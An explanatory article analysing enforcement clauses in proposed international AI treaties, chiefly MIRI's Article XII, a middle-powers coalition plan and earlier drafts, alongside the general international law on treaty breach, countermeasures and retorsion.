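# Treaty clauses that let one party act against another's violation of an AI agreement

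## What is a treaty enforcement clause, and does any AI agreement have one?

A treaty enforcement clause sets out what may or must happen when a state breaks the treaty. Some clauses refer the matter to an international body. Others let the remaining states respond on their own by suspending their obligations, imposing sanctions or, in extreme cases, using force. Researchers who want governments to limit the development of advanced AI have begun to include such clauses in draft treaties, because a limit protects nobody if one country can safely ignore it. No government has adopted such a clause for AI.

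The analysis in War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* starts from a model agreement that makes a useful test case. The United States and China each promise to declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size, and neither may carry out such a run undeclared and unmonitored. Suppose the agreement is in force, and American analysts notice a site in western China that draws tens of megawatts of power, has taken delivery of racks of computers and appears on no declaration. (The example works equally well with the countries swapped.)

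The analysts first have to find out what the building is for. This is verification, which means checking whether the parties are complying with the treaty. The machines inside may be running existing AI models for ordinary customers, which the agreement allows, or training a large new one, and the two can look much the same from outside. Nuclear negotiators had a similar problem in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete test ban needed inspectors on the ground. As War on the Rocks recounts, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both figures reflected how much doubt each government would accept, rather than a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

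Suppose inspectors do get into the building and find the forbidden run still going. Verification has established the violation, but enforcement rules determine what the United States may do about it. A treaty can have detailed rules for verification but none for enforcement.

The United States could respond on its own by no longer honouring its own limits, cutting off trade in chips, sabotaging the violator's computers or bombing the building that houses them. Lawyers call this self-help, which means that a state chooses its response and carries it out without waiting for a ruling from an international body. These responses differ greatly in legality and danger, so a clause that lets a state suspend its own limits does not necessarily let it bomb a building.

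Alternatively, the treaty could provide for collective enforcement, requiring Washington to take its evidence to a treaty body or to the UN Security Council, which would decide what to do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a version of this in which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit large training projects and could pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable. Enforcement through the Security Council is weak in the American–Chinese case because both countries hold a veto, so the Council cannot act against either one without that country's consent.

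A treaty could also set the penalty in advance, so that a violation triggers it without a new vote. The commentators Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr have suggested something similar for companies. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to make access to their combined markets conditional on safety testing and independent audits. A developer that skipped the tests would lose that access. Automatic penalties avoid a dispute over how to respond, but someone still has to establish that a violation occurred.

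An enforcement clause concerns states that the treaty binds, and a signature alone usually doesn't bind a state. A state that has signed a treaty is a signatory. It becomes a party when it has consented to be bound, normally by ratifying, and the treaty has come into force for it. Until then, its main duty under the law of treaties is to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state can remain at this stage for decades. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither had ratified it a quarter of a century later. Writing on AI treaties often calls the bound states "signatories", but an enforcement clause would be of little use against a country that had only signed.

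### What an AI agreement might forbid

The most detailed proposed rules for an AI agreement to enforce come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model.

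During training, a developer runs huge quantities of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, of which there may be hundreds of billions, until its output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). More training compute has generally meant a more capable model, though better algorithms and data let developers achieve more with the same amount.

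The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The upper limit is low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues put the open model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would rule out new training runs on the scale of models that anyone could already download in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a developer planning a run in the middle band reports its code, data and estimated FLOP to the coalition's technical body and gives that body supervised access to the data. American and Chinese on-site inspectors must both approve the run. The technical body then monitors it and may ask for the model's state at set points.

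Counting FLOP is feasible only because large-scale training depends on specialised AI chips, which perform vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel. These chips are expensive, their supply chain runs through a small number of firms, and leading models need thousands of them. The draft therefore controls chips too, and bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

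An H100 training in a low-precision number format at half its rated speed performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them would need around two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a hidden cluster of the permitted size would be a poor way to train a banned model. The same cluster would pass the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, which means the treaty would rely on honest reporting for training runs between the two thresholds. A thousand unmonitored chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in under two weeks, and an enforcement response that took months to agree on would come long after the run had finished.

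Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training algorithms, because better algorithms make any fixed limit on compute less effective. This research is much harder to monitor than a data centre, and they expect to rely on interviews and whistleblowers. The commentary to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls many of the treaty's thresholds best guesses that need further study. It adds that such details might be set outside the treaty, much as inspection arrangements are set outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A party could then face enforcement over a threshold that a technical committee had changed after that party ratified the treaty, so the enforcement clause would have to specify which version applies.

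As for what happens to a violator, the draft envisages sanctions and, "if needed", disruption of the forbidden project.

### What exists at the end of 2026

No agreement between governments comes close to this. The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the 46-member human rights organisation opened for signature in September 2024. Its parties are to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention excludes national defence and sets no limit on AI training, so an enforcement clause would have no training limit to enforce. The parties report to a conference of all the parties, and they are to settle disagreements about what the convention requires by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. This dispute clause authorises no penalty. Homeland Security Newswire's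 *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* counts the convention among a patchwork of instruments that all suffer from limited scope, exclusivity, the lack of an enforcement mechanism or some combination of these.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is not a treaty. President Trump signed it with the heads of six American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, each company is to adopt internal controls on its models, empower a team to carry them out, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

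Commentators disagree about how much a company risks by ignoring the accord. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says a company that breaks a public promise might face action from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, is much more skeptical. It is by a former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investment, whose agreements with companies must by law be enforceable. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls. The word "will" appears only at the end, where they undertake to meet regularly about standards. This wording considerably weakens the Cato Institute's argument, because a regulator would first have to show that the companies had made a promise. Even a successful case would be one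 government disciplining its own firms, which gives no other state any right to respond.

At their summit on 24 September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel between the US and China for AI accidents and emergencies. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reported that a dedicated dialogue was due in November. Lee, who teaches law at Seoul National University, calls the channel an encouraging step in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*. Lee warns that a comprehensive global agreement could take years, and suggests that emergency safeguards may be the minimum common ground available in the meantime. But a hotline doesn't oblige either side to stop anything, so an enforcement clause would have very little to enforce. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use the dialogue to draw up joint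 guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. Those steps would still fall some way short of limits like the ones in the MIRI draft.

Wider diplomacy on AI has met opposition from the countries that matter most. On 23 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards, and Britain's foreign secretary promised to make the control of AI a central issue when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. According to Business Standard's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or build a new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against rival technology blocs and said that countries should be able to choose AI technology freely. Twenty countries and the European Union have called for keeping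 AI under human control, possibly with a global oversight body, but the United States, China and India did not sign, according to The Indian Express. Talks on a binding treaty for autonomous weapons, a narrower subject with a longer diplomatic history, have also suffered a setback, which Goldberg discusses with the UN Foundation's Renata Dwan in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

The Indian Express points to cyber operations as a precedent, but it is a discouraging one for enforcement. A UN group of government experts first met in 2004, and by 2015 it had produced eleven voluntary norms, including one against attacking other states' critical infrastructure. The next round of talks, in 2016–17, deadlocked over self-defence and the laws of war. Governments had agreed on how states should behave but not on how the law of self-defence applied, and that law covers much of what a victim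 may do in response to another state's misconduct.

International lawyers have nonetheless begun to press for binding rules. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argued on 16 September that urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI are needed in response to technology executives' warnings. Harold Hongju Koh was formerly the chief lawyer of the US State Department, so he knows how reluctant governments are to bind themselves. Two months later, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. If they are right, the common objection that nobody could check compliance with an AI treaty loses much of its force. In the test case, though, these measures would only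 help inspectors find the forbidden run. The treaty would need a separate rule on what the other party may do in response.

The Freiburg law professor Silja Vöneky discusses penalties more directly in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*. She notes that high-risk AI, unlike other high-risk technologies, has no international treaty. She thinks lawyers could draft a fairly watertight one as soon as politicians agreed on its aims, and she suggests the Antarctic Treaty as a model because its parties accept unannounced inspections of their research stations. For violations, she distinguishes fines, such as those the European Commission imposes, from liability for damage, which might fall on the company, the state or both. Fines can deter a firm that hopes to stay in business, and liability can compensate people harmed by an AI system, but neither would stop a training run that a government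 had ordered and was hiding. A rival that believed the run could end in catastrophe would want it halted while it was still going, and the drafts that give parties a right to act for themselves are meant for that situation.

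## What would the drafted AI treaties let a party do to a violator?

Of the published drafts, the MIRI text gives a party the most freedom. Its Article XII lets any party use sabotage, seizure or military force to stop someone from building superintelligence, and calls such measures Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues published this clause in November 2025, and the treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a nearly identical Article XII. The two versions differ mainly in who reviews an action afterwards.

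In the American–Chinese test case, the article would let the United States bomb the building in western China without asking anyone first, if its evidence was credible and it met a series of conditions. Those conditions leave much to the judgment of the attacking government.

### When a party may act

Article XII opens with the parties recognising that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten all of them, and that stopping it may require pre-emptive action. To justify such action legally, the draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself against armed attack. It is far from obvious that training an AI model could count as an armed attack.

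The second paragraph gives a party the right to act on credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of any of six articles. These cover the basic ban on superintelligence, the training limits, the rules on holding, making and using AI chips, and the ban on certain research. They do not include the inspection rules, so turning inspectors away would not by itself expose a government to attack, although its rivals would probably treat the refusal as evidence of a more serious violation.

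Nobody has to certify that the evidence is credible. The draft has a separate dispute procedure in which the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, can find a violation and recommend Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues hope the procedure's deadlines are short enough for parties to wait for a ruling. But Article XII doesn't require them to wait, so the United States could act on its own interpretation of the power draw and chip deliveries.

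The evidence must concern activities "aimed at" superintelligence. The definitions in the treaty on the book's website require the parties to assume that unauthorised development beyond the training limits has this aim, even if a company broke the limit only to train a better chatbot. This makes enforcement easier, because inspectors can measure computation but not intentions. It also means that quite a minor breach could trigger the clause.

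MIRI's summary suggests how minor such a violation could be. The agreement limits new models and also prohibits more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, which is further training of a model after its initial training. The sixteen H100 chips that anyone may keep unmonitored could do that much in about ten weeks, and MIRI compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. If the presumption applied to this limit, a laboratory that spent a term adapting a downloaded model could, in theory, trigger Article XII. Only the requirement that any action be necessary and proportionate would protect it from a foreign cyberattack.

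The clause also applies to countries outside the agreement, which makes little sense if read literally, because a country cannot violate a treaty it never joined. The intention is clear enough, though, and the drafters of the book's version admit they are not well versed in international law and expect experts to redo the text. Parties to that version also promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop non-parties from developing superintelligence. A party allied with such a country might therefore have to stand aside while someone else attacked its ally.

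Every party, including small ones, has this right, but none has a duty to use it. Even if all the parties agreed that the building in western China was dangerous, each could wait for another to take the risk of attacking it.

### Last resort, except in an emergency

Under the draft, parties should use Protective Actions only as a last resort, normally after trying other approaches. The draft lists trade restrictions or economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but doesn't specify how long a party must try them. In the test case, the United States might freeze the assets of the company running the site, refuse visas to its staff and take the matter to the Council, where China would veto any resolution. The United States could then claim to have exhausted the alternatives.

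This sequence doesn't apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and the article defines neither term. A large hidden cluster could finish a forbidden run long before sanctions had any effect, so almost any hidden run would be time-sensitive, and the exception may well cover the typical case. The milder steps would matter more for slow violations, such as building an undeclared chip factory.

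### What an action may include

The third paragraph's examples of Protective Actions include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chip clusters, military action to destroy hardware and the physical disabling of particular facilities. These examples suit a data centre but are poorly suited to forbidden research, which can also trigger the clause. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that work on alternative kinds of machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, in which case there would be no cluster to seize. Because the examples follow the words "such as", the draft neither clearly authorises nor rules out action against the researchers themselves, and negotiators would have to settle whether to allow it.

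Parties are to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The attacker defines the mission, so this is a weak safeguard for people who rely on a hospital that shares a power supply with the target.

The limits on purpose are firmer. A party may not use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a government or pursuing wider military aims. The draft prohibits annexation and permanent occupation, but not temporary occupation. Seizing several thousand chips might require a temporary occupation, because troops would have to hold the building until they had removed or wrecked the hardware.

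The acting party must also publish a statement that explains the purpose of the action, identifies the activities and equipment under attack, sets out the conditions the target must meet to end the attack, and promises to stop once the target meets them.

Article XII would require a party to acknowledge its cyber sabotage, which governments don't usually do. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, but neither announced that it had. The party would have to acknowledge the operation at the start or "as soon as security permits", and an intelligence agency could use that phrase to delay for many years.

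### How an action ends and who judges it

An action must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips or other equipment, or when the acting party decides for itself that the threat has abated and tells the agreement's technical body. As drafted, the third condition only lets a party stop early, because the party could not lawfully continue once the coalition had certified that the activity was over.

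The certificate could be hard to obtain. In MIRI's version, the Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China. It must decide unanimously, and its members can veto the technical body's decisions. If the United States were attacking the Chinese site, it could apparently block the certificate and so decide when the attack ended, unless China gave up the chips.

The Council also reviews each action for necessity, proportionality and proper targeting. It has only two members and must decide unanimously, so it could not condemn an American strike unless the United States voted to.

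The book's version makes the reviewers more independent. Its council has the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and the council decides by majority, with no vetoes. It reports to a conference in which every party has a vote. The reviewers could condemn an American strike over American objections, which makes the review more credible but probably makes the United States less willing to join.

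In both versions, a party that misused the clause could face extra monitoring, the loss of AI hardware or a call for sanctions. The council could also recommend Protective Actions against it. Neither Article XII nor the dispute procedure provides compensation for a country wrongly attacked.

The parties also promise not to regard a "measured" Protective Action as provocative, answer it with reprisals or sanctions, or treat it as grounds for using force. A government could escape this promise by denying that the action was measured, and it would be making that judgment while under attack. The promise would probably do more to restrain other parties, and Scher and colleagues say the article is partly meant to keep them from preventing a reasonable action. It would not bind non-parties.

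The ban on retaliation doesn't seem to cover sanctions, because the text treats them as a step that comes before a Protective Action. China could apparently answer American sanctions with sanctions, but could not answer a measured American air strike in kind. MIRI's summary counts sanctions among the actions that Article XII authorises, so the omission may be a drafting error.

### Why the draft states the right openly

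Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the possibility of attack implicit. They state it explicitly because they see deterrence as central to the agreement, and think deterrence works better when every government knows how others might respond to a violation. They are particularly concerned about a government that wrongly expects superintelligence to benefit it, since the fear of losing its data centres might restrain such a government even though it doesn't fear the technology.

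They also argue that an explicit right can include limits that an unspoken threat lacks, such as a ban on annexation and a duty to explain one's actions.

This second argument depends on what states would do without the clause. MIRI's summary assumes that governments that understand the danger may attack a superintelligence project even without it. If so, rules about what to target and when to stop could make those attacks less destructive. But if a government would otherwise hesitate to strike a nuclear-armed rival, partly because it lacked legal cover, the clause would remove one reason for restraint.

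The precedents in the draft do not resolve this. Scher and colleagues cite UN sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but in none of them had the target agreed by treaty that another party could attack it. The only legal text among their precedents, Chapter VII of the UN Charter, gives the power to use force to the Security Council rather than to a single aggrieved state.

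### Why withdrawal offers no escape

A party cannot avoid Protective Actions by leaving. Under *Article XV* of the book's treaty, a party may withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it must place all its chip clusters above the sixteen-chip limit under approved control or make them permanently inoperable. The same applies to other equipment that could help produce superintelligence, such as advanced chipmaking machines. After leaving, it remains subject to Article XII if there is credible evidence of work on superintelligence. The November 2025 draft has the same rule.

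The rule follows from the treaty's premise that superintelligence endangers everyone, whichever country builds it. Article XII already applies to countries that never joined, so it would be odd to treat a country better because it had joined and then left. Scher and colleagues also worry that one withdrawal could start a race in which other parties withdrew too.

The rule for pursuing a state after it withdraws was written with North Korea in mind. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. The precedent cited for the rule is Security Council Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. The resolution does not go as far as the rule, because the Council acted collectively and did not authorise any country to attack.

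Scher and colleagues concede that the duties on a departing state go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for comparison, requires 90 days' notice. These duties could be harsh on a party that had done nothing wrong. In 2019 the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, citing Russian violations. If it similarly left an AI agreement because China was cheating, it would have to give up its own chips, and China could still invoke Article XII if the United States later resumed forbidden training. Governments would notice this before ratifying, so duties meant to discourage withdrawal may also discourage them from joining.

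Scher and colleagues mention some alternatives that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters to shut them off permanently. New chips could require regular licences from several parties, which would stop renewing them for a country that left. Or the parties could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate it. Any of these would let the remaining parties disable a departing state's hardware without bombing it, but each side could also use them against the other in an unrelated dispute.

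### Enforcement by middle powers

The MIRI draft assumes that Washington and Beijing lead. A proposal from late 2025 starts instead with middle powers, countries with substantial economies but little prospect of competing in frontier AI. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, attributes it to two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI. The middle powers would form a coalition to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. Their agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population.

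From then on, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree on red lines, meaning kinds of AI research they considered too dangerous to allow outside a verification system, and set a penalty for each in advance. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.

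All members would impose each penalty together. A developer or government outside the coalition could then predict the penalty for crossing a given line. Joint action is also meant to keep any one member from facing all the retaliation from the United States or China. Under Article XII, by contrast, each party decides whether to act and how.

Economic pressure may fail, because a superpower that thought it was close to superintelligence might accept enormous losses for the chance of a permanent advantage over everyone else. Under the proposal, members would therefore, in extreme cases, treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and could claim a right of self-defence against it. A group of middle powers could invoke that right against the United States.

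Leicht credits the proposal with honesty about what it would take to influence American and Chinese AI development from outside. But he doubts that any government would agree to it, and calls it an "impossible sell". He says the plan would require middle powers to threaten a former ally's critical digital infrastructure. Members would have no easy way to back out, and each could gain a great deal by deserting the others.

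Leicht's point about desertion is hard to answer, because the coalition can share the burden of its own penalties among its members but cannot make the United States retaliate against them equally. The United States could threaten one member with ruinous tariffs and offer another a trade deal. The membership threshold of 20 per cent of world GDP is also a poor measure of the coalition's leverage, which is strongest in the chip supply chain. A group could pass the threshold without the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the machines used to produce most AI chips. Taiwan, where most of those chips are made, could probably take part only through a special arrangement like the one it has for nuclear inspections. Leicht accepts that countries in the supply chain have real leverage. He thinks using it would be economically suicidal, but that a government which felt sufficiently threatened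 by AI might do so anyway.

### Drafts that leave out force

An early proposal, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), written at Conjecture, gives no party a special right to act against another. It would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the same figure MIRI later chose. States must monitor AI development, investigate credible threats and report suspected cases to the UN Security Council. The reporting duty covers any "individual or group" suspected of dangerous development, so it seems aimed more at companies and other private actors than at governments.

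Miotti's draft requires each party to develop and regularly test an emergency plan for halting dangerous development quickly, for instance by stopping a training run as it crosses the limit or by cutting off online access to a model. A government would mostly take these steps within its own borders. When two states disagree about the treaty, they are to negotiate or use other peaceful means. A party may withdraw on six months' notice, and the draft does not keep it subject to enforcement afterward.

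In the test case, this would only let the United States report the violation to a Council in which China has a veto. Miotti envisaged an international agency to enforce the ban, but the parties would only commit to negotiating about creating one.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* also relies on each government to control developers on its own territory. National AI safety institutes would conduct audits, and the states parties would have to enforce any pause the institutes called for. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian projects. An international institution might carry out the inspections, partly to reduce suspicion between states and the risk of conflict.

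The proposal has no further step for a government that ignores the institutes. It grew out of a review of AI agreements proposed since 2023, which examined scientific consensus-building, standard-setting, auditing, verification and incentives as supporting processes, but not punishing states. The review did find some interest in trade as an incentive, including a plan under which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. It describes trade and a share in AI's benefits as the most promising incentives for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

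In the table, "review" means a check on the response to a violation. For the last three drafts, the review column describes the nearest equivalent, because a blank would be misleading.

| Draft | Who may act | Against whom | On what trigger | With what means | Under whose review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Any party, alone | Any state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement | Credible evidence of activity aimed at superintelligence | Sanctions and diplomacy first, except in emergencies; then sabotage, seizure or attack | Executive Council, initially the US and China acting unanimously |
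| *Article XII*, book version | Any party, alone | As above | As above; breaking the training limits without authorisation creates a presumption of that aim | As above | Fifteen-member council by majority, reporting to all parties |
| Middle-powers proposal, late 2025 | Coalition members together; members may claim self-defence in extreme cases | Any outsider, including a superpower | Crossing an agreed red line | Export controls, sanctions, embargo, isolation; force in extreme cases | Members agree on the economic penalties in advance |
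| Miotti, 2023 | Each government at home; the Security Council receives reports | Mainly individuals and groups | Suspected development of dangerous AI | Investigation, reporting, emergency shutdown | Annual conference on how the treaty is working |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | Safety institutes judge the risk; each government enforces | Public and private developers | Unacceptable risk found in an audit | A pause in development | Inspections, possibly by an international institution |

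## What can a wronged state do if the treaty gives it no special right?

If an AI agreement has no enforcement clause, general international law still gives a state some remedies when another party violates it. The wronged state may suspend or end the agreement, withhold other things it owes the violator, or take unfriendly steps that were lawful all along. None of these remedies includes force. A clause such as MIRI's Article XII would add to them, so its value depends partly on how much a state could achieve without it.

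Suppose the American–Chinese agreement has no enforcement clause, and inspectors have confirmed that the machines in the building in western China are carrying out an undeclared training run above the limit.

### Suspending or ending the treaty

The general rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law.

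Article 60 allows a party to a two-party treaty to end the treaty, or suspend all or part of it, if the other party commits a material breach. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds, or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". The hidden run would almost certainly qualify, because the agreement's purpose is to prevent such runs.

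A smaller violation would be harder to classify. Suppose China declared a permitted run three weeks late. The definition depends on how important the provision is, not on how serious the violation is, so American lawyers could argue that the duty to declare is essential because nobody could check the limit without it. Chinese lawyers would reply that a late declaration hardly defeats the purpose of the treaty. Negotiators could avoid this argument by having the treaty list which violations count as material.

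The Convention also sets out a slow procedure. A state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months, except in cases of "special urgency". If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one after twelve months, either side may start a conciliation process at the UN. A hidden run could be over within two weeks, so the United States would certainly claim special urgency. It might also argue that these details do not bind it because it is not a party to the Convention. But it could not wait indefinitely, because a state that knows about a breach loses the right to suspend if it acts as though it accepts that the treaty continues.

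Now suppose that Japan and forty other countries have joined the agreement. In a treaty with many parties, Article 60 gives the others three ways to respond to a material breach:

- All the other parties, if they agree unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either in their relations with the violator or for everyone.
- A party that the breach "specially affects" may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
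- Any party may suspend its own obligations towards everyone, if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the others.

Suspending a training limit towards only one country makes little sense. If Japan suspended the limit towards China and trained a forbidden model, it would also break its duty to Canada. Suspension towards China alone would only be useful for duties that Japan owes to China separately, such as admitting Chinese inspectors.

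The third option fits AI better. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafted the Convention, gave disarmament treaties as an example, since each state disarms on the understanding that the others will. An AI limit probably works the same way. If so, a single hidden cluster could release every party from the treaty. That might deter a government that values the agreement, but a government that regrets joining could end it by cheating.

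### Countermeasures

A state may also respond by breaking some other obligation it owes the violator. This is called a countermeasure, a non-forcible act that would normally be unlawful but is allowed because it responds to another state's earlier wrong. The International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law.

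In the test case, the United States might, as a countermeasure, freeze Chinese state assets that it would normally have to leave alone, or ground Chinese airlines despite an aviation agreement. Suspension under Article 60 stops an obligation from applying, whereas a countermeasure leaves the obligation in force but temporarily excuses the state from honouring it. A state can also take countermeasures against any breach, material or not, so the United States could use them against the late declaration.

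A countermeasure must aim to bring the violator back into compliance, not to punish it, and must end once the violator complies. If several measures would work, the wronged state should choose one it can reverse. The state must first demand that the violator comply, give notice of the planned countermeasure and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. It must also keep using any dispute procedure that applies between the two states, and it may not violate fundamental human rights or diplomatic immunity.

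Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury. In 1978 a tribunal considered France's refusal to let the American airline Pan Am switch passengers to a smaller aircraft in London on the way to Paris. The United States had responded with an order stopping all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The order was economically harsher than France's refusal, but the tribunal accepted it because the dispute involved an important principle of aviation policy as well as the airlines' losses. In a later dispute, Hungary wrongly abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

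A government that believed the hidden run could end in catastrophe would have a good argument for severe economic measures. The argument for sabotage is more doubtful, because destroying several thousand chips is irreversible, even if the cyber operation fell short of force. Temporarily shutting down the cluster's cooling system would be easier to defend.

The responding state also bears the risk of being wrong. If the machines in the building turned out to be doing permitted work, China would have committed no breach, and the United States would have broken its own obligations without an excuse. China could then take countermeasures. Article XII puts less of this risk on the acting party, because it requires only credible evidence.

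A wronged state may take countermeasures only against the violator. If the United States broke a promise to the Netherlands by blocking a Dutch company's shipment to China, it could not use China's violation as a defence against a Dutch complaint.

The right to take countermeasures belongs to an injured state, which in a two-party agreement is the other party. In the larger agreement, Japan would qualify if the breach specially affected it or radically changed the position of every party. The hidden run might well change every party's position in this way, but the late declaration would not. If Japan did not qualify, it could still demand under Article 48 that China stop violating a rule that protects the parties' common interest, and could ask for reparation on behalf of any victims.

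Lawyers disagree about whether Japan could do more than make demands. The Commission's Article 54 preserves the right of uninjured states to take "lawful measures" but leaves open whether these include countermeasures. In 2001 the Commission called state practice on this embryonic. In 2022 Western governments froze the reserves of Russia's central bank, although Russia had attacked Ukraine and not them, and lawyers still argue over whether this created a precedent. A coalition of middle powers that wanted to punish a superpower's AI project would have to rely on the same uncertain right unless its members could show that the project had injured them.

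Under Article 55, a treaty can replace most of these rules with its own. An AI agreement could provide that any forbidden run injures every party, which would settle whether Japan counts as injured. It could also shorten the notice period to a day, or require parties to get permission before they retaliate, as members of the World Trade Organization must. Whether it could authorise force depends on the UN Charter.

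### Retorsion

A wronged state can respond with retorsion, which means an act that is unfriendly but lawful, such as ending voluntary aid, expelling diplomats, refusing visas or declining to sell goods that no treaty obliges it to sell. It needs no legal excuse for such an act, so it can act even if the other state has done nothing wrong, and it does not have to give notice or act proportionately.

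This is probably where the United States would have the most leverage in the test case. It restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China for years without any AI treaty. It could cut off sales immediately unless the agreement had promised China chips in return for its compliance, in which case the cut-off would need to qualify as a suspension or a countermeasure.

Retorsion is also the main lawful response if the hidden cluster is in a country that never joined the treaty, since that country would have broken no obligation. But a government can only withhold what it still supplies, so if the United States had already banned chip sales for other reasons, it would have given up much of its leverage before the violation.

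### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet Union and the United States spent most of the 1980s disputing the purpose of a Soviet radar. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside a country could help guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space.

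The United States called the radar a violation but hesitated to call it a material breach. Documents in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* record the arguments of officials who opposed that step. Four years had passed since the discovery, and the United States had already protested and demanded that the Soviets dismantle the radar. Construction seemed to have stopped, and the Soviets had hinted that they might take the radar down as part of a new treaty on strategic weapons. Some twenty senators, however, wrote to press for a tougher line.

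In July 1988 the main government agencies voted three to two to recommend that President Reagan declare a material breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (1988). Declaring one would have let him end the treaty or commit a comparable violation in reply. Moscow still denied any violation, but later that month it offered to dismantle the radar, apparently because of this recommendation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

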